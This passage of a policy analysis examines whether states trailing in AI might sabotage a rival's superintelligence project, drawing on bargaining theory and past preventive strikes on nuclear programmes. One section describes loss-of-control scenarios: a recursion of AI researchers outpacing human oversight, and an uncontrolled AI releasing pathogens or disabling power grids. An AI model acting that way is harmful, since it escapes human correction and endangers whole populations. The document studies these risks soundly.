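Part of the compute gap is Beijing's own choice. Washington loosened its controls in late 2025, and House records show that it approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. According to Lohn, Beijing accepts shortages now to build up its domestic industry. Beijing may also, in Lohn's view, fear depending on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis, and export controls make that fear more reasonable.

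Chinese companies have also evaded the controls. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips, and Lohn puts the total at billions of dollars' worth. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.5 kilowatts, that would be about a million chips, more than Washington approved.

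Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent restricted chips in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since then. The rule may widen the compute gap, but it also gives China another reason to make its own chips.

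### Withholding minerals

China's closest equivalent to the American controls is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven of these metals, including two essential for the strongest magnets in missiles and electric vehicles. In October 2025 Beijing added five more and extended its controls to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

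Beijing suspended the October measures for a year as part of a deal between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. China also extended, until 27 January 2027, its suspension of a general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these metals, and China still prohibits sales to American military users. A Chinese trade researcher told the Global Times, in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility. The extension also lets Beijing restore the ban at short notice.

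China could slow the leader's production of chips and weapons by withholding minerals, though this would not improve China's own models. The threat to stop exports is mainly useful for bargaining, because it can discourage new American controls or help remove old ones. If China did stop exports, it would lose sales and encourage other countries to open mines and refineries. Those would take years to open, so the threat is strong now but will weaken if the United States prepares for it. American chip controls have the same weakness, because they reduce American sales and encourage China to make its own chips.

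### Nuclear forces as insurance

A state that doubts it can keep up in AI can make sure it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The US Defense Department estimated China's arsenal at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The expansion began before the current AI race, so it is not evidence that Beijing fears American AI. Beijing says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and would never use nuclear weapons first.

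More warheads provide insurance, whatever the reason for building them. If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, as in the earlier example, going from 200 warheads to 600 cuts the chance of losing them all from 13% to about 0.2%. But one breakthrough in detection could threaten many warheads at once, so spreading them among silos, trucks and submarines helps more than adding warheads to launchers the attacker can already find.

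Using nuclear weapons as insurance does not narrow a trailing nation's gap in AI, and it protects the government's survival better than its influence or wealth. The leader can respond with more missiles or better missile defences, which may lead to an arms race that leaves both sides poorer and no safer.

### Russia and the middle powers

Most states cannot follow the leader closely enough for these measures to make them contenders. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry but one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. It can rely on those weapons for its survival and on Chinese open-weight models for much of the AI it needs. This makes it increasingly dependent on China, which might not share its best models in a crisis.

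Middle powers without nuclear weapons depend more on buying access, which can be conditional. Under the November rule, the United States now requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears some will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sales are reported, so an American cloud provider in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

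Chinese suppliers give these countries an alternative. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI services in emerging markets, and developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models, according to Chan. A government that can turn to either side can bargain for better terms. Downloaded weights are the only form of access that a supplier cannot withdraw. They also bring dangers. The House investigators describe attacks on several large South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

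Allies that supply the leader can bargain together. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each supply something the American AI industry needs, and they could jointly make continued supply depend on early access to new models, a share of the gains or limits on how Washington uses its lead. So far they have more often helped to enforce American controls. Each relies on the United States for its defence, and each could do better by making a private deal while the others held out. Joint pressure is therefore likely only if they come to fear American dominance more than they value American protection.

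Building a frontier model together would free them from both suppliers, but it would be very expensive. According to Chan, four American companies alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

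## Why might a trailing nation find a rival's dominance intolerable?

A trailing nation can live with second place by copying the leader, adopting AI widely or buying access to it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that second place would be unbearable if the leader had superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper introduced MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage threats.

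### The argument

Their case has three premises:

1. A rival that controls superintelligence could end a state's independence.
2. A rival that loses control of superintelligence endangers everyone.
3. No state can trust a rival's promise to behave well.

If all three are true, a trailing nation's survival is at risk whether the leader's project succeeds or fails, and nothing the leader says can change that. The trailing nation therefore has a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

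To support the first premise, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The state's main advantage would be how fast it could invent new weapons, rather than any one weapon. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that most military gaps are harmful but bearable, whereas this one would probably let the leader dominate its rivals completely. They consider an intelligence recursion the most plausible route to such a gap.

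A trailing nation might find a rival's dominance intolerable even if it kept its government and territory, because it could be left with little say over trade, alliances and disputed land. This is easier to defend than the claim that dominance would threaten the nation's survival, which is doubtful because the leader would struggle to overcome a large nuclear arsenal.

On the third premise, Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful use only. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that states could deliberately build trust, but they also explain why that would be difficult. American conduct today, when other states can still push back, is weak evidence of how the United States would act if they could not. American intentions could also change, because new leaders take office or because the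 prospect of overwhelming power changes the current leaders.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the few people who controlled a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. The institutions that made the country's promises believable might then no longer be able to enforce them.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that rivals could consider a bid for dominance an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. This is harder to accept, partly because AI companies build the same models for ordinary customers. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller also notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not. But a government can have a strong motive to attack without a good legal case.

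### Why rational states fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. Leaders may know things about their own strength or resolve that their rivals do not, and have an incentive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to honour it.

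Better information can prevent wars caused by uncertainty, but not those caused by commitment problems. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the example of Britain, which went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims. A trailing nation that learned exactly how far ahead its rival would soon be might likewise become more willing to fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and gives more weight to commitment problems.

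In Fearon's account of preventive war, unlike the usual one, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austria-Hungary feared would threaten its survival. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Similarly, China could fear American superintelligence without expecting an invasion, if it expected that Washington could dictate terms over Taiwan.

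### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 in total, which yields 1 now and 9 later. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it. The trailing state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and it would lose 1 by fighting, whatever the result. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4.

Suppose that the leader's AI will soon cut the trailing state's chance of winning to 10%. A later war would be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1, or −0.1, to the trailing state. That is worse than giving up, so the leader would not have to concede anything then. The leader can offer at most today's share, which is worth 1, to keep the peace. Attacking now is worth 4, so the trailing state attacks.

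Both sides would have preferred a deal. If war also reduces the leader's payoff by 1, the leader too expects 4 from fighting, while an even split would give each side 5. The leader would gladly promise that split today. But the trailing state knows that once the leader is stronger, it could keep the later 9 for itself.

The leader sharing some of its later gains would not solve the problem. With a 90% chance of winning, the leader could get 0.9 × 9 − 1, or 7.1, from a later war, so it has no reason to hand over more than 1.9 of the later 9. With today's share added, the trailing state would get at most 2.9, which is still less than 4.

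Let q be the trailing state's chance of winning later, and suppose the leader concedes only what it must. Unless q is very low, waiting is worth 1 + (9q − 1), or 9q, to that state. A deal therefore holds only if q is at least 4/9, or about 44%. Unless war is very costly, the trailing state can tolerate a small fall in its chances but not a large one.

| Cost of war to the trailing state | Later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
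|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 4.5 | Peace |
| 1 | 30% | 4 | 2.7 | War |
| 1 | 10% | 4 | 1 | War |
| 4.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |
| 6 | 10% | −1 | 1 | Peace |

Nuclear retaliation could raise the losses from war to 6 or far more. The trailing nation would then always do better to give up the entire stake than to attack. If the losses are between 4 and 5, war is still worth something to the trailing nation, but the leader can offer it more than that from today's share alone.

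A trailing state might hope to avoid that loss by launching a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government could judge that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would lead only to a limited war. Suppose such an attack had the same 50% chance of winning the stake and caused a loss of 1, but a nuclear war would add a loss of 50. The expected loss would stay below 4 only if the chance of escalation were under 6%, so the government would need to be very confident that it could control a war between nuclear powers.

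### Sudden and gradual shifts

Powell shows that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Bargaining fails when the shift in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

Suppose that the stake yields 1 a year for ten years, that the trailing state loses 1 by fighting whether or not it wins, and that its chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year, from 50% to 10% after eight years. For the trailing state, a war at the start is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4, and a war a year later is worth 0.45 × 9 − 1, or 3.05. The leader can make up the difference of 0.95 from the first year's yield. It can do the same in each later year, so the trailing state never has a reason to attack. If the whole decline happened in the first year, that year's yield would be too small to make up the difference,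 and the trailing state would attack at the start.

An intelligence recursion is therefore more dangerous than a steadily growing lead, even if the final lead is the same. Katzke and Futerman also think only a rapid leap is likely to bring a decisive military advantage, because gradual gains would spread to other countries. If AI changes military power mainly through years of building factories and training, governments will have time to bargain.

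In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that the states most likely to start major wars are dominant military powers that expect a deep and irreversible decline. China fits this description poorly because it is not the dominant military power and has been gaining strength for decades. But Copeland also thought a declining state needs less of a military advantage to attack when it faces only one other great power. Rendall and colleagues draw on his work to suggest that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

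In these bargaining models, the shift in power simply happens. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), treated it as the result of a state's choice to invest in military power. If a rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, the state does better not to invest, so power doesn't shift and there is no war. War becomes possible when the rival is unsure whether the state is investing. The rival may then attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

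AI fits the uncertain case better, because recursive self-improvement may look like ordinary product development to outsiders. The United States would also find it harder to cancel its AI projects than a weapons programme, because private companies run them for profit.

### When the leader loses control

Rivals also have reason to intervene because the leader could lose control of its AI. This danger does not depend on the leader's intentions, since even a completely sincere government could build a system it could not restrain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state began a recursion.

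Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a recursion in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed, so people could check very little of the work. They think a recursion at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is, and report that experts disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control.

A state that builds superintelligence also imposes part of the risk on countries that had no say in the decision. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence. A third country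 would face the same 10% risk without gaining America's protection against China.

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such odds with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. A government that would accept a 10% risk has a limit more than 30,000 times as high.

Katzke and Futerman see the dangers of dominance and lost control as linked. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be the worst kind to lose control of, and it would probably have to improve so quickly that there would be little time to make it safe. Doubts about whether AI could defeat a nuclear power therefore weaken the argument about lost control, but less than the argument about dominance, because an uncontrolled AI could release a deadly pathogen or disable power grids even if it couldn't find a nuclear power's submarines.

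The risk of losing control of superintelligence is a better reason for countries to agree on limits than for one to attack alone. If a trailing nation is also racing to build superintelligence, disabling the leader's project would remove only one source of that risk. The attacker would also face most of the retaliation, while every other country would share the benefit of a successful attack, so each would prefer that another country act.

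### Belief in dominance

A government acts on what it expects, and Patell and Guest argue that a perceived threat could raise the risk of preventive action even if dominance were technically impossible. In the worked example, let s be the probability that the trailing government gives to the fall in its chances from 50% to 10%. Otherwise it expects them to stay at 50%. Waiting is then worth

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 4.5.

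This is less than 4, the value of fighting, if s is more than one in seven. So a government could attack even if it thought there was about an 85% chance that nothing would change. If war cost 3 instead of 1, s would have to be more than one in three. At a cost of 4 or more, fighting would not be better than waiting even if the change were certain.

Such beliefs could easily be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. A trailing government may also misread private research as state power. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. An American company's claim to be near superintelligence could alarm Beijing in the same way, even if the company made the claim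 mainly to attract investors.

Misjudgement can also prevent an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction and see no reason to fight over it. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might accept the United States reaching AGI first if they expected China to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory. These beliefs fit China's emphasis on adoption, but they could change quickly after a dramatic demonstration.

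### What would break the argument

A trailing nation may have reason to fight now even if it expects the lead to be temporary. Suppose the leader is superior for three years, after which the trailing nation's chance of winning returns to 50%. If the leader takes everything in the meantime, the trailing nation gets 1 in the first year and could expect 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 from a war over the last six years. The total of 3 is less than the 4 it could get by fighting now. If the leader takes only half during its three years, the total rises to 4.5, and the trailing nation waits.

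A trailing nation may tolerate a rival's temporary lead only if the rival uses it with restraint. But the rival might try to make its lead permanent. Mueller notes that a state with AGI could itself be tempted to launch a preventive attack to preserve its advantage.

Gains that spread without the leader's permission are more reassuring because they do not depend on a promise. With a war cost of 1, the trailing state would be as well off waiting as fighting if it could count on 3 of the later 9. It might get that much by running open-weight models in its own factories and hospitals. But these gains would help less if the government cared mainly about its position relative to the leader, or if the most valuable gains were military.

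A guarantee would work if the leader could not break it after becoming stronger. Fearon observes that a rising state may even benefit from giving up some of its new power, since this can prevent an attack. European states once did this through "compensation", letting rivals gain territory to match their own gains. The leader in AI could share chips or access to its models to keep the trailing state's chance of winning above 44%. But sharing would also strengthen a rival that might not reciprocate, which is one reason reassurance is difficult.

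An attack may also fail to stop the programme. The earlier condition for an attack compared the trailing nation's expected loss from falling behind, (1 − p)L, with the cost of attacking, K, and assumed certain success. If the attack has only a probability a of ending the threat, the condition becomes

a(1 − p)L > K.

In the earlier example, with an expected loss of 80 and a cost of 40, the attack is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could sabotage today's AI projects quite easily, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. Damage to data centres would leave the researchers and most of their knowledge intact, so it might only delay the programme. If the attack also persuaded the leader to build its next system in secret, the attacker could end up less secure.

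Poor odds do not always deter a desperate government. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. In the formula, a very large expected loss can likewise justify an attack that will probably fail.

### Does Russia have the strongest motive?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the best models. Unlike China, Russia has little prospect of catching up. Nuclear weapons are also its main claim to great-power status, so it would lose more than most countries if AI made them useless. And it has the means to threaten an attack that no leading nation could ignore.

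There is little direct evidence of how Moscow sees a rival's dominance in AI. Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, quoted in Foreign Affairs, shows that he thought the technology important, but not that Russia would start a war to stop another country from leading.

Russia's response to American missile defence is a better test, because that technology also threatened to weaken Russia's deterrent. Russia looked for ways around the defences, such as the Poseidon torpedo, which were far safer than attacking the United States. Fearon argues in the same collection that even a state without AGI would have many such options. The comparison is imperfect because missile defence developed slowly and never came close to being able to stop a Russian attack.

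In the worked example, Russia's large arsenal also weakens its motive to attack. The arsenal would make any war more destructive, and it makes Russia's bargaining position less likely to collapse because AI would have to neutralise thousands of warheads. Russia would have a strong reason to attack only if it expected nearly all its warheads to become useless soon.

Powell describes another reason for war that may fit Russia's case better. A state may prefer to fight if it expects deterring a rival indefinitely to do it more harm than trying to remove the threat. Russia's economy is so much smaller than America's that countering each new generation of AI-designed weapons might ruin it. But a war with the United States would also ruin Russia, probably much sooner.

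Even a successful Russian attack on American AI projects would leave China in front. Russia would then have to attack China as well or accept Chinese dominance. It might find Chinese dominance easier to bear than American dominance. But it could also leave China, which has more at stake in the race, to stop the United States.

A country with a small nuclear arsenal and no AI industry, such as North Korea, may have more to fear than Russia, because a disarming strike against it is more plausible. But North Korea is less able to damage the leader's AI programme, and any attempt would risk the war that its nuclear weapons are meant to prevent.

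## When have states attacked a rival's technology programme before?

Most of the evidence on whether states attack a rival to stop it acquiring a powerful technology comes from nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries that did not have nuclear weapons. Governments have also planned many attacks they did not carry out.

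### Norway, Iraq and Syria

During the Second World War the Allies feared a German atomic bomb. German reactor research depended on heavy water, and its only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid failed in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the production equipment in February 1943, but the plant was working again within months. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it that November, which set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann. When Germany tried to move its heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so these attacks carried no risk of starting a war.

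Israel did take that risk in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back. Iran's air force had slightly damaged the same reactor in 1980.

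It is still disputed whether the raid worked. Osirak was under international inspection and was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapon ten years later.

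*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, takes a more favourable view, arguing that events after the raid delayed Iraq for much longer than the physical damage would have. France did refuse to give Iraq's nuclear programme any further help. But it took the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end the covert programme, and Israel could not have counted on either in 1981.

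In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria that North Korea had helped to build and that was not yet operating. Israel had first asked the United States to do it. President George W. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. But few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Of the three attacks, this was the clearest success, but it also had the easiest target, since Syria had a single unfinished reactor, relied on foreign help and was much weaker than Israel.

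### Iran, from sabotage to war

Iran spread its nuclear programme across several sites, some of them deep underground. The first major attack on it was covert and used Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed. The worm damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges but soon made up the loss. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Neither government admitted responsibility, which probably made it easier for Iran not to respond with force. Iran did build up its own cyber forces, and American prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacks on US banks.

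By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June, and the United States joined it. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, US intelligence agencies had thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, a delay of roughly six months.

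CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission claimed a setback of "many years". The two estimates may describe different things, since building one bomb from uranium that survived the attack would be much quicker than rebuilding an industry.

Iran had hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it, but *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that its growing nuclear capability made it less secure between 2023 and 2025. A country may be in most danger when its programme is advanced enough to frighten its rivals but has not yet produced a weapon to deter them.

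The second campaign followed three rounds of talks in February 2026. The United States wanted Iran's enriched uranium moved abroad, but Iran had offered only to dilute it at home, which it could later have reversed. This was a commitment problem in the sense used in bargaining theory. Oman, which was mediating, said both sides had agreed to send technical teams to a meeting the following Monday, but the United States and Israel attacked on Saturday, 28 February. In eight months, limited strikes on nuclear sites had grown into a war against the Iranian state. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists President Trump's military aims as preventing an Iranian bomb, destroying Iran's missiles and navy, and weakening its allied militias. Trump also hoped that Iranians would overthrow their government.

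The war did little further damage to Iran's nuclear programme. In May, sources told Reuters that the estimate of nine months to a year had not changed, partly because the American strikes concentrated on other targets. Some analysts added that few major nuclear sites remained that bombs could easily and safely destroy. Meanwhile, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about 20% of the world's oil supplies.

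The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran says it will keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war ends permanently. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* notes that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the inspectors' absence to advance towards a weapon. But nobody can rule it out, which gives Israel and the United States a reason to attack again. In July Trump said the United States would "pretty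 soon" hit Pickaxe Mountain, an unfinished site that earlier attacks had spared, according to ABC News' *What is Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

### Attacks that governments dropped

In the late 1940s the United States could have tried to keep its nuclear monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons. The government never adopted the idea. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and knew little about where the Soviet programme was. Planners expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning western Europe, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be immoral. Officials also believed they had more time, because American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

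China's nuclear programme alarmed President John F. Kennedy so much that he seriously considered attacking it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending in Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 American diplomats sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but he was not interested. State Department analysts then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, which might miss hidden facilities and lead to a wider war. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the next month. The United States came to accept China's arsenal, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972 to seek better relations.

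The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese soldiers had fought on the border. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had only a few dozen nuclear weapons. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration made clear that it opposed an attack. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September, and border talks began in October.

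Historians disagree about why Moscow held back. American opposition and the prospect of a long war with the world's most populous country were both good reasons not to attack. Soviet leaders may also never have intended to attack, and may have made the threat to get China to negotiate, which it then did.

Other governments have dropped plans for similar reasons. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme, according to its defence secretary, William Perry, but it made a deal instead. The deal lasted several years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so dropping an attack does not always turn out as well as it did with China.

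### What predicts an attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Three conditions made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and very different foreign policies. Their coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) got the same figures when they reran the analysis with the original data, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the interpretation is right.

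Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of military retaliation did not deter states. This seems to conflict with the American decisions on China and North Korea, where officials held back partly because of the likely military consequences. The difference probably arises because their data count a government as having considered an attack even if it drew up a plan and then abandoned it over those consequences. Fear of retaliation may be much more likely to stop governments from carrying out attacks than from planning them.

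The two researchers later studied the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. In 1991, for example, some Iraqi plants escaped because the United States did not know they existed. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. At that stage the attacker has the weakest legal case, since it cannot claim the danger is imminent.

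In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) used these results to forecast that an attack was less likely than press coverage implied. Only two attacks since 1941 had come in peacetime, both by Israel against countries it had fought several times, and Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would achieve much, because Iran's facilities were dispersed and perhaps partly hidden, and Iran had the experts to rebuild them. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the first argument no longer applies, but the doubts about what an attack could achieve have held up well.

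Such attacks may also be growing more common. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig finds an overall upward trend between 1942 and 2023, though from a small number of cases.

An American attack on a Chinese programme would meet all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions, since the two countries fought in Korea, China is autocratic and their foreign policies diverge. A Chinese attack on an American programme would meet only two, because the United States is a democracy. None of the non-nuclear states that Fuhrmann lists as having been attacked were democracies.

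These statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about a contest between the United States and China. Fuhrmann records one attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state, in which Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles landed far from the plant.

### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

In 2026 Iran attacked data centres, which AI depends on. On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli campaign began, Iranian drones struck two in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

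AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, disrupting banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) reports that an Oracle data centre in Dubai was the next to be damaged, a month later, and that Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

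Some of the damage was permanent. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported in September that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline and that the company could not recover data held only in one of its Emirati zones.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it did computing for the US military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Vogt and Kollars think Iran also aimed to punish American companies and the Gulf organisations that relied on them, and to threaten more damage if its demands were not met.

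Iran's strikes on data centres were not a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Iran was already at war and hitting American bases and civilian infrastructure across the region, so it did not have to decide whether data centres were worth starting a war over. It was also not competing for the lead in AI, and losing cloud services in the Gulf would hardly slow the laboratories that build American frontier models. The strikes are much better evidence that data centres would be targets in a war that began for another reason, such as a conflict over Taiwan.

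### How similar are AI and nuclear programmes?

An attacker can find a large data centre more easily than a buried enrichment plant, because the building is huge and needs a great deal of power. It is much harder to learn whether the computers inside are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions, which satellite images cannot show. A nuclear test shows that a country has the bomb, but an intelligence recursion could begin unnoticed. A government that wanted to stop a rival at that point might attack years too early, or too late.

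AI is also less concentrated than the programmes that Israel destroyed in Iraq and Syria. Several American companies have frontier models, and each uses many data centres, so the United States resembles Iran more than Syria in this respect. Chip production is more concentrated, but an attack on Taiwan's factories would hurt most of the world's economies, including China's.

A country could replace lost chips fairly quickly. Suppose its AI compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, and an attack destroyed half of it. If new chips kept arriving on the old schedule, the country would regain its previous level in ln 1.5 / ln 3.3 years, or about four months. But the chips would need buildings and power, and the damage in Bahrain and the Emirates suggests that restoring those could take longer.

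Models are easier to protect than machines because a developer can keep copies of the weights in many places, whereas Iran's surviving uranium can't be copied. Skilled people are harder to replace than models. An analysis published by Georgia Tech found that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that knowledge "can't be bombed" but that know-how can be destroyed. He thought Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Automated research would make AI programmes less vulnerable to the loss of skilled people.

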